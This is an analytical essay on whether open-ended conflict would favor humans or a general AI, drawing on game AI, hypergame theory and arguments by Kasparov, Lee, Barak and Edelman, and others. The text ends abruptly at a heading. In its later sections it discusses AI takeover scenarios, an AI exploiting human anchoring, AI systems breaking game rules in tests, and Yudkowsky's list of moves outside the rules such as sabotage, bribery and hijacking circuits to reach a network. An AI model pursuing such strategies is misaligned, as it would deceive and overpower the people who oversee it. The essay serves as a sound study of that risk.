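# Does open-ended conflict favor humans or a more inventive AI?

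## Closed games, open conflicts and moves outside the rules

Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and a growing number of other games. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this superiority would carry over to a real conflict between humans and an AI. Optimists argue that a conflict, unlike a game, has no fixed rules, so people who were losing could do something the machine had never trained for, such as cutting its power or turning the contest into one it did not expect. The usual reply is that a machine able to seriously threaten people would have much broader abilities than a chess program, and if it were also more inventive than its opponents, it would be more likely than they were to make moves the other side had not prepared for. Both sides assume the conflict would be open-ended but disagree about whom that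 would help.

A *closed rule set* is known to all the players and fixes in advance every permitted action and its consequences. A player's *action space* is the set of all actions that player could take. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, compared action spaces across games. Go has at most 361 moves a turn, one for each point on the board. StarCraft II, a video game in which each player runs an economy and an army in real time, has about a hundred million if one counts possible mouse clicks, and a commercial simulation of air and naval war has ten billion or more. Even an action space of that size is closed if the software already contains each order and its effects. Real conflict has an *open action space*, meaning that nobody can list everything a government, a crowd or a clever engineer might do.

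Military planners run exercises of both kinds. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, call a wargame quantitative if each turn offers discrete types of move whose consequences follow from the rules. In a qualitative wargame, players can describe any action possible in real life, and a moderator decides the outcome. Some games look more open than they are. In the board game Diplomacy, players can promise and threaten freely, but the orders they give their armies must be of the few types in the rulebook.

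An *unlisted move* is an action that is possible in the world but missing from the opponent's understanding of the contest. A trick that one side has rehearsed for years is still unlisted if the other side has never thought of it or has dismissed it as impossible. A *general agent* is a system that can pursue goals across many kinds of task, including tasks outside its training, unlike a program built for one game.

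### What the game-playing programs had in advance

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both drew on large collections of human games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, began with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules, and passed human level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours by playing against itself. In poker, the program Libratus outplayed four professionals over 20 days in 2017. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how AlphaStar learned StarCraft II from human games and from a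 league of programs playing one another. DeepMind (2019) announced that it ranked above 99.8% of active players, which is elite play but not a victory over the world's best. Programs took longer to master the board wargame Stratego than most other games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated player in the game's history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents a program that beat the two strongest human players of the online strategy game Generals.io 189–67 and 32–18. Each of these programs had the rules from the start, a score that determined the winner, and as many trial games or trial lines of play as its makers could pay for.

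The Generals.io program shows how large those advantages are. It scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and had at most 4,761 actions to choose from, nine for each square of the largest board. Its simulator ran more than 40 million turns a second on a single graphics processor, and when Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in it, the simulated board matched the official one on every square of every turn. Even so, the program could not at first learn the full game, because a player moving at random almost never wins. The researchers had to start it on boards where the two bases were two to six steps apart, then move them farther apart in stages. An adversary in a war is unlikely to let an AI learn in stages like this.

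This kind of training has become much cheaper. Goodman and colleagues estimate that one training run of AlphaZero cost $250,000 or more, while Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. But the system still needs something to practice in. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying their method suits problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

A game can involve surprise and secrecy and still stay within its rules. Libratus won partly by "overbets", unusually large bets that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), were not part of top-level play at the time. Its opponents had not expected them, but the rules of no-limit poker had always allowed them. In Stratego, a player does not know which of more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces the opponent has chosen, but does know that it is one of them. An unlisted move involves a different kind of ignorance,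 because the player's list of possibilities does not include the true one.

Closed games also offer a guarantee that open conflicts do not. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that secures a certain average result whatever the opponent does. A program that comes close to that strategy has little need to adapt, and Ataraxos did not adapt at all during its match. Its human opponent knew this and had three weeks and 20 games to look for a weakness. One former world champion considered this arrangement a large handicap for the machine, but the opponent still won only once. However, the guarantee covers only moves the rules allow, and strong game programs have lost even to odd legal play where their training had left a gap.

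A real conflict supplies none of these advantages in full. No rulebook lists the moves, and nobody can compute exactly where a given move will lead. The score is also vague. "Capture the enemy general" fully defines the goal in Generals.io, whereas a government at war has to weigh lives against territory and may change its mind about what counts as winning. A real conflict also happens only once. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the famous results all came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her own robot arms could learn basic physics in simulation, but a task like screwing on a bottle cap took practice on real objects. Military staffs do simulate parts of a campaign, and physics is the same in wartime, but no side knows everything that physics and human beings permit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI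 risk, calls a setting this large and irregular a *rich domain*. People have no rulebook or replays either, so lacking them handicaps an AI only if it depends on them more than people do.

That depends on what kind of AI it is. AlphaZero was general only in a limited sense. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists it as a method that generalizes to three games, but each trained copy plays only one of them. Programs built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, come closer to general agents. Hogan and Brennen had a language model small enough to run on a gaming laptop play the leaders of two invented countries in a dispute over a province. The model had no training for that game and no menu of moves, but its choices varied sensibly with its instructions. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 of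 20 when both were told to put national aims first. So a machine can at least propose moves without a fixed list to choose from. The experiment could not show whether the moves were good, because the model also moderated the game and wrote the outcomes.

### When the players are in different games

Standard game theory assumes that the players share one description of the contest. The economist George Shackle complained in 1972 that this leaves out "surprise, the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper (2021) quotes this passage in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* and sets out to answer it. Peter Bennett had offered an earlier answer in 1977 with the *hypergame*, a model of a conflict in which the players hold different pictures of what game they are in. An ordinary game consists of players, their available actions, and their preferences over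 the outcomes. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as H = (N, {Gᵢ}), where N is the set of players and Gᵢ is the whole game as player i perceives it, including the actions i believes the others have.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors between a player who knows all three actions and one who does not recognize scissors as an option. Paper looks safe to the second player, since it beats rock and ties with itself. The first player can then win every round by playing scissors. In a first-level hypergame, neither player suspects that they see the game differently. In a second-level one, at least one player does, and can take the other's blind spot into account. The introduction *hypergames 101* explains that a hypergame can look like an ordinary game to each participant, so the player with the blind spot may notice nothing.

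The classic application is Bennett and Dando's 1979 study of the fall of France in 1940, which Brumley (2003) summarizes in *HYPANT*. The French command saw two possible German attacks, one on the fortified Maginot Line in the south and one through Belgium in the north. It planned to meet a northern attack head on and to answer a southern one by bringing the northern troops down to hold the line. Bennett and Dando found no fault in this plan from a game-theoretic standpoint, since it covered every option on the French list. But the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, for which the French had no plan because they had considered such an attack infeasible. The standard example of an unlisted move therefore reflects an error of judgment more than a lack of imagination, and a side that wants to avoid the same mistake has to check its reasons for ruling moves out as well as think of more moves.

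Brumley also describes the Normandy landings of 1944, which involved no unlisted move because both sides knew that the Allies could land at Normandy or Calais. The Allies misled the Germans about which site the Allies preferred, partly by letting them learn that the Allies were buying maps of the Calais region. This kind of deception is also possible in closed games, and programs that play poker and Stratego are good at it.

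Later theorists reworked the subject as games with unawareness. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) point out that the usual techniques for handling missing information assume every player is aware of every possible move. They drop this assumption by specifying, at each point in a game, which continuations the player whose turn it is can conceive of. War is one of their motivating cases, since a technology that the enemy has no idea of can be decisive. They also consider a commander who suspects that the enemy has some move available but can't say what it is. Their model represents the suspected move as a "virtual move", a blank entry in the enemy's list with a guess at how much damage it would do. Halpern and Rêgo remark that such a suspicion may encourage peace overtures.

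Using an unlisted move reveals it to the opponent, a drawback that ordinary good moves don't have. In Schipper's simplest example, one player can do a job alone or delegate it to another, but doesn't know that the other has a third possible action. The first player delegates, and the other takes the unforeseen action, earning 10 and leaving the first with nothing. Next time, the first player keeps the job. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because sensible play shows at least one player that their understanding of the game was wrong. He distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player becomes aware of new ones. He also proves that in any finite game rational players can reach a point where play reveals nothing new, even if they still understand the game differently. With an open action space, there is no comparable assurance that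 discoveries will stop before the war ends. His players also maximize their payoff one round at a time, so unlike armies, they never save a surprise for a more important occasion.

### A worked example

Early hypergame models only ranked outcomes from better to worse. Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima extended them to numerical payoffs and mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The following illustration uses both, with invented numbers. An attacker picks a route, and a defender who cannot see the choice picks a response. Each cell gives the attacker's probability of winning.

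| Attacker's route | Guard north | Guard south | Guard center | Demolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| South | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Center | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At first both sides know only the northern and southern routes, so the game consists of the four cells at the top left. If the defender guarded one route more often, the attacker would take the other and win more than half the time. Each side does best by tossing a fair coin, and the attacker wins with probability 0.5. Game theorists call this the value of the game, because the attacker can guarantee at least this probability of winning and the defender can keep it from going higher.

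Now the attacker notices a central route that the defender hasn't thought of. The defender keeps tossing the coin, which is perfect play in the game the defender knows about. The attacker takes the central route and wins with probability 0.9.

Suppose the defender then learns of the central route and becomes able to guard it. Let *g* be the probability of guarding the north, and the same for the south, and let *c* be the probability of guarding the center, so 2*g* + *c* = 1. The attacker wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6*g* on either old route and 0.9 − 0.7*c* on the new one. The defender wants these to be equal, since the attacker would otherwise take whichever was higher. The defender therefore guards the north 30% of the time, the south 30% and the center 40%, which gives the attacker a 0.62 chance of winning on every route. The attacker now uses the central route only 30% of the time. Surprise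 had raised its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.90. Discovery lowers that chance by 0.28 to 0.62, which is still 0.12 higher than when there were only two routes.

The defender then finds a new move, a demolition that holds the attacker to 0.3 on every route. The defender uses it every time, so the value of the game falls to 0.3, below its starting value of 0.5.

The action space was equally open when the attacker gained and when the defender did. Once both players know of a new row in the table, it can help the attacker but can't hurt it, and the same is true of a new column for the defender. In an open conflict either may appear, so openness alone favors neither side. The advantage depends on which side finds unlisted moves, judges them correctly, can carry them out, and adapts faster to the other side's. Evidence on AI systems, people and past wars is relevant to the question because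 it bears on these four abilities.

Each of them can fail while the others hold. An attacker may find the central route but misjudge it. If the road is so bad that the true chance of success is 0.4, an attacker who believes it is 0.9 does worse than one who never found the route. An attacker may also judge the route correctly but have no vehicles that can cross it, so its chances stay at 0.5. A defender who cannot find the missing route can still prepare for it in the way Halpern and Rêgo's virtual move suggests. For example, a mobile reserve might hold the attacker to 0.6 on any route, known or unknown. The reserve is a mistake if the defender is certain there are only two routes, because the coin toss concedes only 0.5. But if the defender puts the probability of some unknown route worth 0.9 at *q*, the coin toss concedes 0.5 + 0.4*q*, and the reserve is the better choice once *q* exceeds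 one quarter.

The benefit of adapting quickly depends on how long the conflict lasts. Over ten separate engagements, a defender who learns of the central route after the first can expect to lose about 6.5, and one who learns of it after five can expect to lose 7.6. If the first engagement decides everything, the defender's ability to adapt makes no difference, and the attacker's chance of winning stays at 0.9.

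## The case that open conflict favors humans

Some people expect humans to do better in an open-ended conflict because they think AI systems lack something people have, such as a sense of which question matters or the ability to explain an unprecedented event. If they are right, humans keep the advantage as long as machines lack it. Others point to features of the world, such as secrecy and chance, that would limit any planner, however clever. Those limits will not go away, but they limit human planners too.

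### Closed and open systems

Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue, thinks it is a mistake to generalize from games. In a talk transcribed under the title *Garry Kasparov*, he calls chess, Go and the video game Dota "closed systems" because people give the machine its rules and its target. He sees "no automatic transfer" of what a machine learns there to open-ended systems. Machines can ask questions, he says, but "they don't know what questions are relevant". In SiliconANGLE's *AI will never surpass humans, says former world chess champion Garry Kasparov* (2018), he said more bluntly that a machine will never identify the right question in an open-ended system. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, did not change his mind. He replied that people had designed the program, had set the terms on which it learned, and still had to judge when it was good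 enough to stop (Fortune, 2018).

The claim about transfer was accurate for single-game programs like AlphaZero. He repeated it in 2022, onstage with Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders. According to IoT World Today's *Knowledge gaps, inaccuracies remain a weak spot for AI*, Campbell agreed that most AI was as narrow as it had been in 1997, but noted that systems based on large language models had begun to do more than one thing in the previous two or three years. Those systems are the relevant ones for a question about war. Any information a language model has about war comes largely from what people have written about it, so the model doesn't need to carry anything over from chess.

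People's skills don't automatically transfer either. In Sana's 2025 interview *Garry Kasparov*, Kasparov said that some of what made him strong at chess "probably worked against me elsewhere".

Kasparov's point about the right question is harder to assess. In the same interview he borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that deciding is computation while choosing is human. Tracing a computer's decision back far enough leads to a command, whereas a person can stop at "I want it". If this is right, an AI never starts a conflict of its own accord, and the danger lies with whoever gives it orders. Kasparov believes this. "Humans still have a monopoly on evil," he says in an interview excerpted by Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Weizenbaum's distinction may be a reason to doubt that an AI would start a war on its own, but it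 is no reason to think people would win one. Once a conflict has started, the AI has some aim, wherever it came from, and a question is relevant if its answer bears on that aim.

Kasparov has a better argument, which is that people correct their mistakes faster. He says AlphaZero overrates bishops against knights because bishops came out ahead in most of the positions it met in 60 million games. He guesses that it would have to lose 100,000 games before it corrected the error, while a person would start adjusting after two or three. He admits he couldn't exploit the weakness himself, though he could help another computer do it. An AI that learned this slowly in a war would be in trouble against any opponent who survived its first surprise. But this handicap applies to programs that improve only by replaying the same game. A language model can use a correction that someone types into its instructions,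 without playing at all, although most of what it knows stays fixed once training ends.

By September 2026, Kasparov was also giving a different reason for calm. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), he complains that predictions of doom are "light on specifics" and points out that an AI can't manufacture the equipment for a biological weapon by itself. This objection is about what an AI can physically do, so it would hold even if machines asked excellent questions.

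### Induction and abduction

Logicians distinguish two ways of reasoning beyond the evidence. *Induction* generalizes from past cases. If the enemy has shelled a bridge every night this month, a commander expects shelling tonight. *Abduction* infers the best explanation of a surprising or unprecedented situation. When the shelling stops, the commander may guess that the enemy now wants the bridge intact because it plans to cross, an idea that generalizing from previous nights could not have produced.

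*We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues against AI commanders on the grounds that war demands abductive decisions, machine learning relies on induction, and neither form of logic can substitute for the other. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data or computing power will not fix the problem. They restrict the argument to "narrow" AI, though it sounds the most permanent of all the optimists' arguments. In a note, they say that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research program could lead to it, citing Erik Larson's *The Myth of AI*. They therefore offer no view on how a general agent would fare if somebody built one.

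Even for language models, it is doubtful that being trained by induction limits them to induction. Training adjusts a model until it predicts text well, which is induction on an enormous scale. But a good deal of human writing, including diagnoses, accident reports and detective stories, explains puzzling events, and a model that continues such writing well has to come up with plausible explanations. Whether it can do the same for events unlike anything it has read has to be tested, and recent AI inventions are part of the evidence.

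Hunter and Bowen make another argument that would apply to any computer, however general. They call *undecidability* the biggest hurdle for AI in war. A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is Turing complete, meaning that players can arrange the cards to carry out any computation a computer could. No program can therefore work out the winner from every possible position. If a card game is beyond complete calculation, war presumably is too. But humans have no such procedure either, and some are still much better at Magic than others. Undecidability rules out a perfect general method, but it leaves plenty of room for one player to be better than another.

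*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) comes closer to a test. It describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The AI was Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

Wilcox and Metcalf illustrate abduction with a July 1 exercise in which Army officers training as strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The officers could use the AI system Donovan, and their final proposal was much less aggressive than its first recommendation. Afterwards the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan had not brought it up. Wilcox and Metcalf consider this a failure of abduction because Donovan could not suggest a consideration that nobody had given it.

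The students missed Taiwan as well, so they did no better than the model on this point. The facilitator noticed the gap by induction, having seen a pattern in earlier groups. Taiwan is also a familiar consideration in a crisis with China, and much of the text that language models learn from discusses it, so the model probably had the relevant knowledge and failed to bring it up. That is a real fault in an adviser, but Wilcox and Metcalf set out to demonstrate a different one. They also don't report what the students typed, or whether the same request, repeated or put to another model, would have produced a mention of Taiwan.

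The July 18 game showed a different weakness, this one in the human players. A team from a course for army staff officers asked Donovan for a plan early in a Pacific scenario. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team saw the flaw about thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. An AI could exploit this tendency to mislead people.

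Wilcox and Metcalf themselves describe the evidence from both exercises as "anecdotal and experiential". They add that the models in their experiments could not calculate reliably, reason about real geography or remember long exchanges, and that the technology has already advanced. These are faults of particular systems, and the exercises provide very little support for the deeper claim that machines by their nature can't reason about the unprecedented.

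### Prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) takes an economic approach, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognizing a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting next week's attack. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a machine can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the bother of carrying an umbrella. If *p* is the chance of rain, *w* is how bad it would be to get wet and *c* is how much bother carrying it would be, the umbrella is worth carrying when *p* × *w* is greater than *c*. Better forecasting improves the estimate of *p* but doesn't change *w* or *c*.

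Machine learning has made prediction easier, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the human judgment that goes with it to become more valuable, just as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper. Machines can take over more when there is more data and the goal is easier to state in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Goal easy to define | Machines do better: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
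| Goal hard to define | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

War tends toward the bottom right of this table, where data are poor and people dispute what the goal is. An intelligent enemy pushes it further that way. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI gets good at solving a given problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The enemy might adopt tactics that are hard to detect, pursue aims nobody anticipated, or corrupt the data the machine learns from. It might also place its forces where attacking them would be morally controversial. Each of these puts the machine *out of distribution*, in situations unlike those in its training.

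This is probably the most careful statement of the idea that people can beat a machine by changing the rules. It is convincing as an account of how to fight an army that relies on trained predictors. But Goldfarb and Lindsay say they are discussing machine learning, not progress toward "artificial general intelligence". They assume the AI always belongs to a human organization that supplies its goals, and they conclude that people remain important inside an army that uses AI. An AI fighting people for its own aims would not need them to tell it how to value outcomes, and it could also try to change the problem itself.

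Judgment can also be a weakness, and Goldfarb and Lindsay call it "a strategic liability" in the subtitle of their essay. If an army's strength depends on people agreeing about what they are fighting for, the enemy will attack that agreement with disinformation, subversion and moral controversy. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect alliances and whole societies to become targets. They were writing about human enemies, but an AI could use the same methods, and the side that needs more people to agree would be more exposed.

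The economic argument also depends on people continuing to add something. Campbell divides the history of a field into four phases. In the first, computers are too weak to help a strong player. In the second, they do some things well while people stay in charge. In the third, they are very good but have gaps that people can fill. In the fourth, where Campbell puts chess, people can hardly improve the computer's play. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, recall that teams of a human and a chess engine used to beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans no longer helped. Kasparov disagrees and thinks a person who understands an engine's weaknesses can still help it. But if Campbell is right, the value of human judgment rises in the middle phases, and nothing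 guarantees that a field will stay in them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's main conclusion has lasted among military writers. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, repeat it, and the introduction to *Fighting with Data* (2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, denies that armies will gain an advantage by replacing military judgment with faster computation. It recommends combinations of people and machines that adapt better than the enemy does. (A note beneath the introduction discloses that someone wrote it with AI assistance.)

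### How chess differs from war

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that superhuman intelligence would yield much less power than chess leads people to expect. The article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who often compare humanity facing a superintelligence to a person playing a chess engine. Lee expects fast progress in AI, takes the prospect of superhuman systems seriously, and doesn't think people have any "special sauce" that machines could never reproduce.

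Chess engines are far ahead of the best human players. In an earlier essay, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Lee put the engine Stockfish's rating at 3545 and that of the best human, Magnus Carlsen, at 2839. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points lower can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game. With a gap of 706 points, Carlsen would score about 1.7 points in 100 games, if ratings earned against machines are comparable to ratings earned against people.

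Lee gives three reasons why a gap like that would not appear in a war. First, generals never see the whole battlefield the way chess players see the whole board. Second, the rules of chess are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. A program Lee wrote as a student listed every sequence of four moves, scored the final positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best first move. Nobody can list every sequence of moves in a war, even four moves ahead. Third, chess players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas an AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

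The first reason, hidden information, is the weakest. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, Stratego and StarCraft, which all hide information from the players. Hidden information limits both sides, and which side it hurts more depends on who has better secrets. People can keep plans on paper, out of an AI's reach. But Barak and Edelman note that even the makers of modern AI systems don't fully understand how those systems work, which makes an AI's intentions hard to read, though people who control the computers can at least copy the system and study it.

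The point about looking ahead is stronger, but a reader of the earlier essay spotted a difficulty. The five-point value of a rook is a rule of thumb that people worked out from experience, not part of the rules of chess. Lee's program needed it because it could not search to the end of the game. AlphaZero learned its own rules of thumb. So machines already cope with games too large to search, by the same general method that people use. But in a real war, they lose the chance to develop those rules of thumb over millions of practice games.

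Chess offers some evidence about conflict between unequal forces. Kasparov told Sana that an engine running on a phone can now give top grandmasters a knight at the start of a three-minute game and still win, and that he had recently watched two of them lose this way. A large enough advantage in skill can therefore make up for some missing material, at least when the opponent has little time to think. But this doesn't show that skill could make up for missing almost everything, and an AI that began with no army or territory might be in that position. Much depends on what it could obtain and how quickly.

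Lee also points to the Second World War, when Alan Turing helped break German codes and Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb. Churchill and Roosevelt were less brilliant but never came close to losing control to them, since only governments could mobilize the resources to enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages. The example shows that ideas need resources, but it is weaker evidence about a contest between the clever and the powerful, because these scientists were few, worked at human speed, and were not trying to overthrow anyone.

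Lee's remaining objection is that cleverness can't replace trials in the real world. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament, and generals often say that no plan survives contact with the enemy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Lee interviewed, replied that a smarter designer would choose designs that need less testing, just as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. Both can be right, because a smarter designer may still need some trials, even if fewer.

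Lee turns a line from Yudkowsky and Soares against them. They compare training an AI to evolution, which produced the peacock's tail, and say of evolution that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee sees no reason why a superintelligence should find battles, elections and living cells any more predictable. If he is right, an AI could not be sure its plan would work. But the people opposing it could not be sure of their plans either, and the AI would only need to guess better than they do to win.

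### The prediction horizon

Barak and Edelman grant that an AI might one day be far better than people in many fields and might pursue long-term goals, but they doubt that it would be much better at long-term strategy. By this they mean planning over years, among large numbers of people, where nobody can confirm that a plan is good until it has run its course. In their view, an AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and the real contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and people using AI tools of their own.

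Barak and Edelman explain why with a drawing of how prediction gets harder with time. For events in the near future, errors are small and modest skill is enough. Further out, errors grow, and the best possible forecast requires more skill and data. Eventually extra intelligence stops helping, and even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming average weather for the season. They call the drawing a cartoon, and it contains no data, but weather forecasting follows the pattern. Elaborate computer models beat simple methods over days and weeks and lose their advantage after that.

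A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the returns to better information diminish. Suppose that small errors about the state of a conflict double every two days, and that a forecast is worthless once the error reaches 100%. Human planners start with an error of about 3%, or 1/32, which takes five doublings to reach 100%, so they can forecast ten days ahead. An AI starts with an error a thousand times smaller. That adds about ten doublings, or twenty days, so the AI can forecast thirty days ahead. Information a thousand times better has made its forecasts reach only three times as far, and after day thirty they are as worthless as the humans'.

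But the AI is still ahead from day ten to day thirty, and it is never behind. It can also make a new forecast every morning. Chaos ruins plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but it is much less of an obstacle to an opponent who looks a few weeks ahead, acts, and looks again. A conflict might also be over before the forecasting horizon matters. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which they class as a short-term skill, and a decisive cyberattack could take hours.

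A second argument is that long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. An AI that receives a reward only at the end has less to learn from as the task gets longer. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt of 20 steps succeeds about 36% of the time and one of 100 steps about 0.6% of the time. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, but the real world can't be reset. Training for the Generals.io program started with easier boards, which got around a mild version of this difficulty. The difficulty is a serious obstacle to training an AI directly on wars, but an AI that learned general skills on shorter tasks and then applied them to a war would avoid much of it.

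As evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests for men who later entered various occupations. The table shows most of the figures they reproduce.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
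| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Of the occupations compared, politicians and chief executives make the longest-range decisions and earn the most, but they score lower than doctors and lawyers. Barak and Edelman reason that if leading a company or country depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They concede that companies might be hiring the wrong people, but think this is implausible given how much chief executives earn.

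The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An occupation's average score reflects how people get into it. Doctors have to pass years of examinations that resemble the army's test, and mayors have to win votes. To learn what intelligence adds to leadership, we would have to compare how well cleverer and less clever leaders do in similar posts. The closest comparison in these figures suggests the opposite conclusion, since the chief executives of larger companies score higher than those of smaller ones and earn nearly three times as much. The test also runs only from 1 to 9, with 9 about two standard deviations above the mean, so nobody could have scored at the level that Barak and Edelman looked for. Every group in the table lies within one standard deviation of every other. We can therefore infer little about a mind well outside the human range from the differences between Swedish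 mayors and doctors. The figures do show that a society can function well with people of moderately high ability in charge of cleverer ones, which is also Lee's point about Churchill and Turing.

Barak and Edelman are skeptical about manipulation too. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. The example shows that persuasion can fail, but people still decide where the dog lives, what it eats and whether it has puppies, without having to persuade it.

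A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected more generally that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so ruling out the danger would require showing that every such plan fails. Barak and Edelman claim only that their conclusions are more likely true than false. Still, diminishing returns don't rule out a successful plan. If elaborate strategies are usually worthless, an AI that recognizes this will look for the exceptions or for a simple strategy.

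Suppose that with probability *n* events take a course nobody could have planned for, and the AI then wins with probability *b*. Otherwise planning matters, and the AI wins with probability *s*. Its overall chance of winning is *nb* + (1 − *n*)*s*. Assume the AI is much the better planner, so that *s* is 0.9, and that unplanned events favor neither side, so that *b* is 0.5. The AI then wins 90% of the time when events are fully predictable (*n* = 0), 70% when *n* is 0.5, and 54% when *n* is 0.9. With these values, more unpredictability reduces the AI's advantage but never puts the humans ahead.

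However, a coin toss may be the wrong assumption for what happens when both sides' plans fail. The result may depend on who has more people, equipment and room to recover from mistakes. If humans have that advantage, *b* might be 0.1, and the AI's chance of winning then falls to 50% when *n* is 0.5 and to 26% when *n* is 0.8. Chaos favors people under those conditions, but only because they would probably win a war in which neither side could plan.

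## The case that a general AI would find more and better moves

The argument that open-ended conflict favors the AI starts from the number of possible moves. The world permits far more actions than anyone has considered, and some would work better than the ones people know. Finding those actions and telling the good ones from the bad takes thought, and a superhuman general agent is by definition better at thinking than people are. So the more possibilities a contest contains, the larger the agent's lead should be, and people should be even further behind in an open-ended conflict than in chess.

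If this argument is right, the AI would be better than humans at finding and judging unlisted moves, and probably at adapting to those the other side makes. The argument doesn't cover the fourth ability that mattered in the route example, carrying moves out, which may take trucks, soldiers or money.

### Rich domains and the chess game in a room

Most of the vocabulary for this argument comes from Yudkowsky. He calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones, and if our knowledge of how it works doesn't let us prove that a given event or goal is impossible. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. He roughly ranks domains from least to most rich: abstract tic-tac-toe, abstract chess, abstract Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe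 ranks above abstract Go because real players have bodies and bank accounts, which make more strategies possible.

He illustrates this with ways to win a chess game against someone in the same room. You could choose moves that are likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy them, or make them forget something. You could bribe them with candy or an offer to let them win later games. You could also drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces while they look away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that your opponent appears to have cheated. A machine might force a badly designed circuit to act as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter machine there. Or it might skip the game and get whatever winning was supposed to bring in some other way.

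The argument depends on how a general agent differs from a chess engine. Stockfish can only choose among legal moves, however strong it becomes. A general agent makes chess moves only as long as they serve its goal, and some AI systems have already broken the rules of games in tests. But people can also act outside the game, and a person could do nearly everything on the list. Most of the entries also require hands, money or a presence in the room, so an AI without these would have to find someone to act for it.

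### Moves people can't imagine or wouldn't recognize

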